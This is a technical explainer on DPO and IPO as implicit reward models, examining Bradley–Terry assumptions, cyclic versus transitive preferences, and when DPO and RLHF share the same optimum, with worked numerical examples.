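# DPO and IPO as implicit reward models, and whether they need transitive preferences

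## Pairwise preferences, rewards and transitivity

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and identity preference optimisation (IPO) train a language model on human judgements about which of two responses is better. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first uses these judgements to train a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, and then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses. DPO and IPO skip the separate network and train the language model directly on the comparisons. One can still compute a score for each response from the probabilities that the trained model gives to its responses. *Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO.

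Giving each response a single numerical score always puts the responses in order, but human comparisons don't always produce an order. A majority of raters can prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no three scores can reproduce that cycle. Whether DPO and IPO rely on there being no such cycles is harder to determine than it seems, partly because "preferences that come from a score" has a weak meaning and a much stricter one.

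### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model gives a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Researchers call this distribution the policy, π. Training starts from a model already fine-tuned on good demonstrations, and a fixed copy of that model serves as the reference policy, π_ref.

Rafailov and colleagues describe the usual way to collect preference data, which is to draw two responses to the same prompt from the fine-tuned model, ask a person which they prefer, and record the preferred response as y_w and the other as y_l. Developers can also collect many pairs from one ranking. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Pairs from the same ranking are strongly correlated, and when the researchers shuffled all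 the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit after a single pass. A single ranking cannot contain a cycle, so any cycle in such data must come from combining separate rankings.

Separate rankings of the same options can differ. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers labelled some four-way comparisons themselves. They agreed with one another about 60 per cent of the time, although they shared an understanding of the task and were trying to be consistent.

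RLHF uses the comparisons in two stages. In the first, developers fit a reward model r by minimising, on average over the dataset,

−log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss is small when the preferred response scores well above the other. (Both r and π depend on the prompt too; the notation leaves it out wherever a single prompt is enough.) In the second stage they look for the policy that maximises

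average of r(y) over responses y drawn from π, minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π shifts probability towards responses that π_ref rarely gives. The weight β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Without the penalty, the policy could drift to responses unlike any in the comparison data, where the reward model's scores are unreliable, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the first-stage loss nor the best policy in the second stage, so only the differences between rewards for the same prompt matter.

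### The preference matrix and the Bradley–Terry model

The preference probability p(y ≻ y′) is the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers y to y′. With ties excluded, p(y ≻ y′) and p(y′ ≻ y) add up to one. The preference matrix contains these probabilities for every pair of responses to one prompt. For ten responses, it has 45 independent entries, whereas a list of ten rewards has only nine independent values, because adding the same constant to every reward does not change the predicted preferences. A reward model therefore cannot represent every preference matrix exactly.

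In practice, nobody observes the whole matrix. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with a public arena that ranks chatbots. The arena had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, raters typically compare each response with another only once. The network has to estimate nearly all the other entries from similarities between responses and an assumption about the form of the matrix.

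That assumption is nearly always the Bradley–Terry model:

p(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)).

A reward gap of zero gives a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. The first-stage loss above is the negative log-likelihood of the observed choices under this formula. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) collect the known justifications for the formula in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. They trace it to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928; Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Elo chess ratings use the same formula. Under the formula, the log-odds of a preference, log(p/(1 − p)), equal r(y) − r(y′).

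Sun and colleagues apply this to human raters. In their account, each response has a fixed underlying utility, and each rater adds a personal bias to each response and picks the one with the higher total. For every pair of responses, the difference between the biases follows the same standard logistic distribution, as it does when the biases are independent draws from a common Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail). This is a strong assumption about disagreement, because it treats differences of taste as independent noise around a shared opinion. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defends the model as a useful approximation that often works well.

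### Cyclic, transitive and additive preferences

Preferences are transitive if, whenever a majority prefers A to B and a majority prefers B to C, a majority also prefers A to C. They are cyclic if the majorities form a loop, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. They are additive if the log-odds of preferring A to B equal A's reward minus B's, as Bradley–Terry requires. Additive preferences are always transitive, but the converse often fails.

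Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every rater is consistent. Suppose the first of three raters ranks the responses A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. The first and third prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. Each majority is two thirds, and together they form a cycle. This is Condorcet's paradox from voting theory. To fit these preferences, Bradley–Terry would need three equal reward differences that sum to zero, so each difference would have to be zero and every probability one half. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) gives this argument in an appendix. Sun and colleagues attribute the error to treating the raters' biases as independent, not to the utilities themselves. In this example the rankings are dependent, since a rater who puts A first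 always puts C last.

More data would not remove such a cycle. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) stresses that cyclic inconsistencies can be inherent in the preferences and need not come from error, and that even one person can produce them by applying several criteria. For example, someone who judges responses on accuracy, brevity and tone, and picks whichever wins on two of the three, can produce the same kind of cycle as the three raters.

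*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward as capturing the preferences if it orders the responses correctly, meaning that r(y) > r(y′) whenever a majority prefers y to y′. The size of the gap need not depend on the size of the majority. The paper proves that, for any finite set of three or more responses without exact ties, such a reward exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

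No reward can represent a cycle of preferences, because it would have to fall at every step and still return to its starting value. If there is no cycle, moving repeatedly from a response to one that beats it never revisits a response, so the process ends at one that nothing beats. Ranking that response first, removing it and repeating with the rest puts all the responses in order, and any strictly decreasing list of numbers then serves as the reward. Liu and colleagues also prove that every cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking triples is enough, provided every pair has a majority preference. If raters have compared only A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, the data can contain a cycle of four but no cycle of three.

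If preferences contain a cycle, no reward of any form can match them. If they don't, the theorem guarantees only a reward that puts the options in the right order, and the probabilities it gives may be badly wrong. The paper's abstract describes the result as being about whether a reward model can "represent" human preferences. A reader thinking of Bradley–Terry could easily take this to include matching the probabilities, which the theorem doesn't prove.

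The test for additivity is whether the log-odds of each response against the next sum to zero around every loop of responses. *The Network HHD* (Strang, Abbott and Thomas, 2020) proves that they do exactly when Bradley–Terry holds, as long as no probability is 0 or 1 and the comparisons link all the responses together. If the log-odds are differences of rewards, each reward enters the sum once with a plus and once with a minus, so the total is zero. Conversely, if every loop sums to zero, we can give some response A the reward zero and every other response the sum of the log-odds along any path from it to A. The choice of path makes no difference because loops sum to zero, and these rewards reproduce the log-odds of every pair. For three responses, the test is equivalent to the product rule that Hamilton and colleagues list among the routes to the model, under which the chance that A beats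 B, B beats C and C beats A equals the chance that B beats A, C beats B and A beats C.

Jiang and colleagues use the physics term "scalar potential" for a function that assigns each response a number such that the quantity for any pair of responses is the difference between their numbers. Bradley–Terry rewards are a scalar potential for the log-odds of preference.

The table shows the results of the loop test for five preference matrices on three responses, A, B and C. Each loop total is the sum of the log-odds of A over B, B over C, and C over A.

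| p(A ≻ B) | p(B ≻ C) | p(A ≻ C) | Loop total | Transitive | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.692 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.41 | yes | no |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 9.15 | yes | no |
| 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 4.60 | yes | no |
| 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 2.08 | no | no |

In the row with 0.60 throughout, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, so the preferences are transitive, but they don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. A probability of 0.60 means odds of 1.5, and under Bradley–Terry the odds multiply along the chain, so A should beat C with odds of 2.25, a probability of 0.692. Fitting the model with equally many comparisons of each pair preserves the order but gets all three probabilities wrong, giving 0.567 for A against B and for B against C, and 0.633 for A against C.

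This matrix even satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, a stricter condition than transitivity. *To stay discovered* (2018) defines it as requiring the majority for A over C to be at least as large as the majorities for A over B and for B over C. The row with 0.99, 0.99 and 0.51, an example from Strang and colleagues, fails that requirement but is still transitive. Its loop total is also much larger than that of the three-rater cycle in the last row, so a large departure from Bradley–Terry does not indicate a cycle.

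An Elo fit can also get the order wrong. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a family of three-player games that includes the row with 0.51, 0.99 and 0.51. In these games, A narrowly beats both B and C, and B beats C by a wide margin. The preferences are transitive with A on top, but an Elo fit to all three pairs ranks B first because B has a higher average win rate than A.

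Bertrand and colleagues argue that real games tend to be of this transitive but non-additive kind. They gave each player two numbers, roughly a strength and a consistency, and predicted held-out match-ups better than Elo did across a range of games. On 4.7 million online chess games between strong players, the fitted model was fully transitive once they kept only pairs with more than 80 encounters. The pattern was less clean for the video game StarCraft II. With one such pair of numbers per player, their model can only be wholly transitive or wholly cyclic, barring borderline cases, so the chess result describes the dominant pattern and does not rule out a cycle among some three players. Results for chess players also may not carry over to responses to a prompt. Still, the example and the data show that evidence against Bradley–Terry is not by itself evidence of cycles.

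Writing on language models often conflates the conditions. For example, the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists two assumptions behind Bradley–Terry, that preferences depend only on reward differences and that they are transitive. Transitivity already follows from the formula, and a dataset can be transitive and still violate the model, as in the 0.60 example.

Whether DPO and IPO "need transitive preferences" is therefore two questions. The first is whether some step in the method's derivation assumes or produces a scalar, meaning one number per response. The second is whether the data must come from a scalar, through Bradley–Terry or at least through a common order, for the method to behave as derived. The answers can differ because some scalars, such as a response's average win rate, exist for every preference matrix, even a cyclic one.

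## How DPO reads a reward off the policy

DPO starts from the objective of RLHF's second stage. An exact formula gives the best policy under that objective for any reward. Rafailov and colleagues invert the formula, so that every policy corresponds to a reward, and then train the policy until its reward fits the comparisons.

### From a reward to the best policy

For one prompt and one reward r, the objective is

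Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where the sums run over all possible responses. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

−β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

This would be a KL divergence multiplied by −β if the terms π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) added up to one. In general they don't. Their total is the partition function,

Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β),

and dividing each term by Z gives a proper probability distribution:

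π_r(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective now equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_r). Z depends on the reward, the reference policy and β, but not on π, so maximizing the objective over π means minimizing the KL divergence. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π_r is the unique best policy.

The best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so they add up to one. Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 0.092, 0.041 and 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and β is 0.1. The multipliers are then about 2.5, 1.5 and 1, and the best policy gives the responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

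### From a policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for π_r and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, which anyone with access to both models can compute from the probabilities the models give to a response. The second term cannot be computed in practice, because Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time), there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens.

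Z is the same for every response to a prompt, however, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another:

r(y) − r(y′) = β log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) − β log(π_r(y′)/π_ref(y′)).

The table shows that, for each of the three responses above, the reward exceeds the implicit reward by β log Z, which is 0.051 up to rounding.

| Response | Reward | Reference policy | Best policy | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
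| A | 0.092 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.041 |
| B | 0.041 | 0.333 | 0.3 | −0.011 |
| C | 0 | 0.333 | 0.2 | −0.051 |

So far the derivation has made no assumption about human preferences. Rafailov and colleagues bring them in through the Bradley–Terry model. They suppose that some unknown reward r* generated the raters' choices, and write π* for the best policy under r*. Bradley–Terry depends only on the difference between two rewards, so they can replace that difference with the expression above:

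p(y ≻ y′) = σ(β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) − β log(π*(y′)/π_ref(y′))).

The formula no longer contains the reward or Z. The same substitution works for the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to whole rankings. In that model, a rater picks the top response with probability proportional to exp(r), then picks the next from those that remain, and so on. Z contributes the same factor to the numerator and denominator of each choice's probability, so it cancels again.

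Nobody knows π*, so DPO puts the policy in training, π, in its place and looks for the π that makes the observed choices most likely. For each comparison, the loss is

−log σ(β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))).

This is the first-stage loss of RLHF with the implicit reward in place of a reward network's output. Computing it takes four log-probabilities, one for each of the two responses under each of the two models. Training usually starts with π equal to π_ref, so every implicit reward is zero at first and every comparison has a loss of log 2, about 0.69.

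The formula also implies that a smaller β magnifies preferences more. If 60 per cent of raters prefer y to y′, the odds are 1.5, and the best policy's probability ratio of y to y′ is the reference policy's ratio multiplied by 1.5^(1/β). This factor is 2.25 at β = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarising forum posts, and about 58 at their default of β = 0.1.

### What a training step changes

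Write r̂(y) for the implicit reward β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). A training step on one comparison moves the model's parameters in the direction

β σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) · [∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l)].

The bracket is the direction that raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the other. The factor in front of it sets the size of the step. It is one half at the start of training, rises towards one when the implicit reward puts the two responses in the wrong order, and falls towards zero when it puts them in the right order by a wide margin. If the preferred response leads by 2, the weight is 0.12; if it trails by 2, the weight is 0.88. (The appendix of the paper swaps the two responses in this weight, but the main text has them the right way round.)

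Rafailov and colleagues also tried a simpler method that raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of the others, without such a weight. On summarisation, the resulting model produced long strings of repeated words, which they take as evidence that the weighting matters.

The weight also determines where training stops. Suppose many raters compare the same two responses, and a share p of them prefer y. Each vote for y pushes the gap r̂(y) − r̂(y′) up with weight 1 − σ(gap), and each vote for y′ pushes it down with weight σ(gap). The average push is

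p(1 − σ(gap)) − (1 − p)σ(gap) = p − σ(gap),

which is zero when the predicted probability equals the actual share. If 75 per cent of raters prefer y, the gap settles at 1.10. If all of them do, the push never reaches zero and the gap keeps growing. When y also appears in comparisons with other responses, the same number r̂(y) enters all of them, and it may be impossible for every gap to settle at its own share.

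The loss depends only on how the ratio between the two responses' probabilities changes relative to the reference policy. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out two consequences. The preferred response can have the higher implicit reward and still be less likely than the other, and both responses can lose probability while their ratio shifts toward the preferred one. For example, suppose the reference policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and training changes these to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The ratio of the first to the second has tripled, but both are less likely than before, and most of the probability is now on the third response, which may not have been in the comparison.

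### Which rewards a policy can represent

A separate reward network can output any number for any response, whereas a policy's probabilities must add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can still represent any preferences that such a network can.

"Direct Preference Optimization" calls two rewards equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, not on the response. Such a difference changes neither the best policy nor the preferences that Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce predict, so it doesn't matter which of several equivalent rewards one learns.

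By their Theorem 1, every such class contains a reward of the form β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) for some policy π, if β is positive and the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. Subtracting β log Z from any reward in the class gives a reward of this form, because the inversion formula shows that the result is the implicit reward of the best policy. In the table above, this subtraction turns the rewards 0.092, 0.041 and 0 into 0.041, −0.011 and −0.051.

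Each class of rewards that differ only by a constant contains only one reward of this form. A policy's probabilities add up to one, so its implicit reward must satisfy Σ π_ref(y) exp(r̂(y)/β) = 1. Adding a constant c to every reward multiplies this sum by exp(c/β), so the sum stays at one only if c is zero. Ten probabilities that add up to one have nine independent values, and so do ten rewards if a shared constant is ignored.

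The paper concludes from this theorem that the new form of the reward does not "lose any generality" compared with other rewards. The theorem is stated only for reward classes consistent with Bradley–Terry or Plackett–Luce, but its proof starts from an arbitrary reward and uses no preference data, and every finite reward yields some set of Bradley–Terry probabilities. The theorem does not cover preference matrices that no reward generates under these models. For example, neither a policy nor a separate reward model can match the three-rater cycle or the transitive matrix with 0.60 for every pair under Bradley–Terry.

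The paper's closing discussion makes a broader claim, that DPO trains a model to satisfy human preferences without loss of generality. This is true if the preferences follow Bradley–Terry. For other preferences, the theorem guarantees only that DPO can represent whatever a Bradley–Terry reward model can. The theorem also assumes that π can be any distribution, but a real network may be unable to represent the one required. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that when the network can't, the outcome depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

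### Where a single number per response enters

Any policy that gives every response a positive probability defines one number per response, β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). For the policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the differences around the loop are:

- A minus B: 0.1 × log(0.5/0.3) = 0.051
- B minus C: 0.1 × log(0.3/0.2) = 0.041
- C minus A: 0.1 × log(0.2/0.5) = −0.092

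The differences sum to zero, up to rounding, as they would for any other three probabilities. The implicit reward is therefore a scalar potential by construction, whatever the comparisons look like. This holds even for a model trained on labels from coin flips, or on no comparisons at all. The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", is true of every language model in this sense, but the existence of an implicit reward is no evidence that anyone's preferences follow it.

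For the same reason, if the raters' log-odds don't sum to zero around every loop, no policy can reproduce them all under DPO.

Treating the implicit reward as an estimate of the reward behind the labels requires a further assumption. Rafailov and colleagues make it when they write p(y ≻ y′) as σ(r*(y) − r*(y′)), which supposes that each response has a reward and that the logistic function turns differences in reward into choice probabilities. Labels can satisfy the first part and violate the second, as they do in one of the paper's experiments. The researchers had GPT-2-large write four continuations for each of 25,000 openings of film reviews, scored them with a sentiment classifier, and labelled the more positive continuation in each of the six pairs as preferred. These labels came from a single score per continuation, but the more positive continuation always won, whereas under Bradley–Terry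 the less positive one would sometimes have won.

DPO still worked well there. At every level of KL divergence from the reference policy, it reached a higher average classifier score than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for the second stage of RLHF, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. No policy can beat the exact optimum for those scores at the same KL divergence, so PPO must have fallen short of it. The experiment covers one small model and one simple task with a perfectly consistent judge, but it shows that DPO can find good policies when the labels violate Bradley–Terry, at least when they follow a common order.

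### The same optimum without Bradley–Terry

The original argument that DPO and RLHF have the same best policy assumes that Bradley–Terry describes the raters. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), which introduced IPO, drops this assumption in an appendix. Its Proposition 4 assumes only that some finite reward minimises the first-stage loss of RLHF. DPO's best policy is then the best policy for that reward, whether or not the preferences follow Bradley–Terry.

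To prove this, let r be any reward and π_r its best policy. By the inversion formula, r and the implicit reward of π_r have the same reward gaps. The first-stage loss of r therefore equals the DPO loss of π_r on every comparison, whatever the raters chose. Every policy with full support is also the best policy for its own implicit reward. Now suppose that r has the lowest possible first-stage loss, but some other policy has a lower DPO loss than π_r. That policy's implicit reward would then have a lower first-stage loss than r, which is a contradiction. A similar argument shows that if a policy has the lowest possible DPO loss, its implicit reward has the lowest possible first-stage loss.

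No reward reproduces the matrix with 0.60 for every pair under Bradley–Terry, but if each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting rewards are 0.27 for A, 0 for B and −0.27 for C. With a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the best policy for these rewards gives the responses probabilities of 0.934, 0.062 and 0.004. DPO reaches the same probabilities without fitting the rewards first.

The proposition shows only that the two methods give the same answer, which may not be a good one. If fitting a Bradley–Terry reward ranks the wrong response first, as happens with some transitive preferences, DPO does too. The proposition also applies only to exact optima, and assumes that both methods use the same comparisons and can choose any policy. It requires the loss to have a minimum, which excludes cases such as a response that wins every comparison, where the loss keeps falling as that response's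 reward grows.

Azar and colleagues do need Bradley–Terry for a different result, Proposition 1 in their main text. It adds a third objective to the comparison, which rewards a response by its average log-odds of beating a response drawn from μ, the distribution that supplies the compared responses. If Bradley–Terry holds, this average equals the underlying reward plus a constant, and all three objectives have the same best policy. Otherwise, the third objective can have a different best policy. For example, in the matrix where A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.99, but A beats C with probability 0.51, A's average log-odds are 1.54 higher than B's when μ is uniform. A's best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward is 0.76 higher than B's, and these fitted rewards determine the best policy for both DPO and RLHF.

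Their abstract describes DPO as relying heavily on replacing pairwise preferences with a reward for each response, which fairly describes what DPO fits. Proposition 4 in the same paper shows that DPO still matches two-stage RLHF when the preferences violate Bradley–Terry, as long as a best-fitting reward exists.

### The claim that the equivalence is conditional

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods agree only under a further condition. For every pair in the data, they require the best RLHF policy to give the preferred response a higher probability than the other. The closed-form solution shows when this holds:

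log(π*(y_w)/π*(y_l)) = log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)) + (r*(y_w) − r*(y_l))/β.

The condition fails if the reference policy favours the other response strongly enough to outweigh the reward gap divided by β. Their Theorem 3.5 states that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the condition holds for all pairs, whereas Proposition 4 has no such condition on the reference policy. They assume Bradley–Terry throughout, so the dispute does not involve cyclic preferences.

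RLHF and DPO can agree exactly even when the condition of Yang and colleagues fails, although the theorem implies that they should differ. Suppose there are only two responses, the reference policy gives y a probability of 0.1 and y′ a probability of 0.9, β is 1, and 75 per cent of raters prefer y. The Bradley–Terry reward gap is log 3, or 1.10. RLHF multiplies the odds of y by three, from 1/9 to 1/3, which gives y a probability of 0.25. RLHF's best policy still favours y′, so the condition fails. Three quarters of DPO's training labels favour y, so DPO stops when it predicts a 0.75 probability that y is preferred. At that point the odds of y are three times their reference value, so y again has a probability of 0.25.

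The proof's conclusion depends on using different datasets in its two halves. The half showing that the condition is sufficient uses labels that follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities, while the half showing that it is necessary uses labels in which the preferred response wins every time. With those one-sided labels, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the implicit rewards grows, so DPO overshoots the best policy for the true reward, whose gap is finite.

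This calculation doesn't depend on the reference policy's initial ranking, so with one-sided labels DPO overshoots in the same way when the condition holds. A reward model trained on the same labels would also push its reward gap towards infinity, and RLHF with that reward would move towards the same extreme policy as DPO. The proof instead gives RLHF the true reward, while DPO learns from labels that misrepresent it. Neither setting supports an "if and only if", because the two optima agree whether or not the condition holds when the labels follow the true probabilities, and differ in either case when the labels are one-sided and RLHF has the true reward.

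The paper's main text describes the condition as essential for substituting the policy into the Bradley–Terry formula. According to a clarification in the appendix, the substitution is valid without the condition, but the condition is still required for the objectives to be equivalent, because DPO's optimum lies at infinity.

As stated, Theorem 3.5 conflicts with Proposition 4, and the two-response example supports Proposition 4. They don't conflict when labels are one-sided, because then no finite reward minimises the loss and Proposition 4 doesn't apply. One-sided labels are common because datasets often contain a single judgement for each pair.

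Yang and colleagues' point that a DPO-trained model can keep favouring responses that raters dislike is better supported. When they tested Meta's open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1, their condition failed for 45.5 per cent of the pairs in a preference dataset. The reward gap divided by β averaged only 0.20, while the reference policy's log-ratios between the two responses had a standard deviation of 46.69.

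The exact share is uncertain. An average of 0.20 at β = 0.1 implies an average reward gap of 0.02, which under Bradley–Terry means that raters prefer the winner only 50.5 per cent of the time. More likely, the reward scores were not on the log-odds scale that the formula requires. A larger scale would lower the share, but the log-ratios are so widely spread that many pairs would still fail. Much of the spread may reflect length, since a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens and longer responses tend to have lower totals.

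*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reports a similar pattern in how often a trained model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the other. Even a model that optimised its objective perfectly on the true preferences would sometimes score below 100 per cent, because of the probabilities the reference policy starts with. Many leading models fell short of this ideal score by 19 to 59 percentage points, and DPO rarely reversed the order of two responses. The more strongly the reference policy favours the wrong response, the smaller the loss has to become before the order flips.

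Suppose β = 0.1 and a pair has a reference log-ratio of −47, about one standard deviation in the measurements of Yang and colleagues. By the time the two responses are equally likely, the loss on that pair has fallen from 0.69 to below 0.01, and the weight on further steps is also below 0.01. Training can easily stall before that point. But a policy at that point already predicts that 99 per cent of raters prefer the winner. If the true share is lower, RLHF with the true reward and the same β would also leave the loser more likely.

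Yang and colleagues propose a remedy, constrained preference optimisation, which adds a term to the RLHF objective that directly favours a higher probability for preferred responses. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which another language model judges the answers, the method's length-adjusted win rate was 26.6 per cent, against 25.1 per cent for DPO. When they first fine-tuned the reference model on the rejected responses from a fifth of the data, the gap widened to 27.6 against 17.2 per cent. This suggests that the extra term helps when the reference policy is poor. The results are weak evidence about whether DPO matches RLHF, because the new method optimises a different objective and the main benchmark comparison includes no two-stage RLHF run.

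## How IPO drops the Bradley–Terry assumption and still produces a scalar

DPO's loss uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn differences in implicit reward into choice probabilities. Azar and colleagues instead defined an objective directly on preference probabilities, without assuming an underlying reward. From one version of this objective they derived IPO, a loss that developers can minimise on ordinary comparison data. IPO has a well-defined optimum for every preference matrix, including cyclic ones, and gives each response a single number by averaging its preference probabilities over the responses it is compared with.

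### A general objective for preferences

Azar and colleagues call their objective Ψ-preference optimisation, or ΨPO. For one prompt, it is

average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) over y drawn from π and y′ drawn from μ, minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The sampling distribution μ, which supplies the compared responses, stays fixed during training. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function of the preference probability, and it determines how much a higher probability adds to the objective.

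If Ψ is the log-odds, this is the objective from Proposition 1, which has the same optimal policy as DPO if Bradley–Terry holds. Azar and colleagues object that log-odds overvalue wins that are already nearly certain. Raising a preference probability from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31, and a certain win has infinite log-odds. IPO is named for its use of the identity function, Ψ(p) = p. The same two improvements then add 0.1 and 0.009, and the first term of the objective is the probability that a response from π beats a response from μ.

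For any Ψ, we can carry out the average over opponents first. The objective then becomes

Σ π(y) g(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where g(y) = Σ μ(y′) Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)).

This is RLHF's second-stage objective with g as the reward. The objective of every version of ΨPO therefore contains one number per response, before anyone chooses a loss or trains a policy. For IPO, that number is the average win rate p(y ≻ μ), which voting theorists call the Borda score.

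The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes IPO as "preference model free" because its derivation does not use Bradley–Terry. IPO indeed assumes nothing about how raters' choices arise, but it still has a reward for individual responses. Azar and colleagues note that one could optimise their objective by running RLHF with the average win rate as the reward. They look for another route only because estimating that reward and doing reinforcement learning are resource-intensive. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) defines IPO using this same reward, with the win rate measured against responses from the reference policy.

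### The best policy for any preference matrix

Because the objective has the same form as in RLHF, the best policy follows from the same formula:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ μ)/β) / Z.

Its implicit reward is p(y ≻ μ) minus a constant, so for any two responses

r̂(y) − r̂(y′) = p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ).

Azar and colleagues tested IPO on a preference matrix of four responses, the first three of which form a cycle. The table shows each response's chance of beating each of the others, its average win rate when μ is uniform, and its probability under IPO's best policy with a uniform reference and β = 0.1.

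| Response | Beats y1 | Beats y2 | Beats y3 | Beats y4 | Average win rate | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.498 | 0.117 |
| y2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.378 | 0.035 |
| y3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.438 | 0.064 |
| y4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.688 | 0.783 |

The calculation still works with a cycle, because every row of a preference matrix has an average. The best policy gives y4 the highest probability, since y4 beats each of the others, and a response drawn from this policy beats a uniformly drawn response 64 per cent of the time. But the averages do not preserve the cycle. Three quarters of raters prefer y3 to y1, yet y1 has the higher average because it almost always beats y2. The policy makes y1 nearly twice as likely as y3.

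### From the best policy to a squared loss

The formula for π* contains average win rates that nobody has measured. To get to a loss, Azar and colleagues first turn the formula into equations about pairs. They define the log-ratio gap

h(y, y′) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′)),

which is the difference in implicit reward divided by β. For the best policy, h(y, y′) equals [p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ)]/β for every pair. They combine all these equations into a single loss,

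L(π) = average of (h(y, y′) − [p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ)]/β)²,

where y and y′ are independent draws from μ. The best policy satisfies every equation, so its loss is zero. This is true of cyclic preferences too, because the targets are differences between average win rates and so sum to zero around any loop.

Theorem 2 of the paper says that no other policy is a minimum, not even a local one, as long as μ and π_ref give positive probability to the same set of responses and π does as well. To prove it, describe a policy by its logits, numbers s(y) such that π(y) is proportional to exp(s(y)). The gap h is linear in the logits, so the loss is quadratic in them, and its quadratic part is

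Σ μ(y) μ(y′) (s(y) − s(y′))².

This sum is positive unless all the logits are equal. The loss therefore curves upward in every direction except the one that adds the same amount to every logit, where it is flat. Moving in that direction doesn't change the policy, so only one policy minimizes the loss. This argument assumes that each response's logit can vary independently, which isn't true of a neural network.

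Away from the minimum, the loss and the original objective can rank policies differently. For a policy π, the objective falls short of its best value by β · KL(π ‖ π*), whereas L(π) equals twice the variance, under μ, of log(π(y)/π*(y)). Both quantities are zero at π*. Suppose π* gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and μ is uniform. A policy with probabilities of 0.55, 0.44 and 0.01 has a KL divergence of 0.071 from π* and a loss of 2.56. A policy with 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 has a larger divergence, 0.090, but a loss of only 0.28. If the network can produce only these two policies, minimising the loss selects the second, even though the first has the higher objective value.

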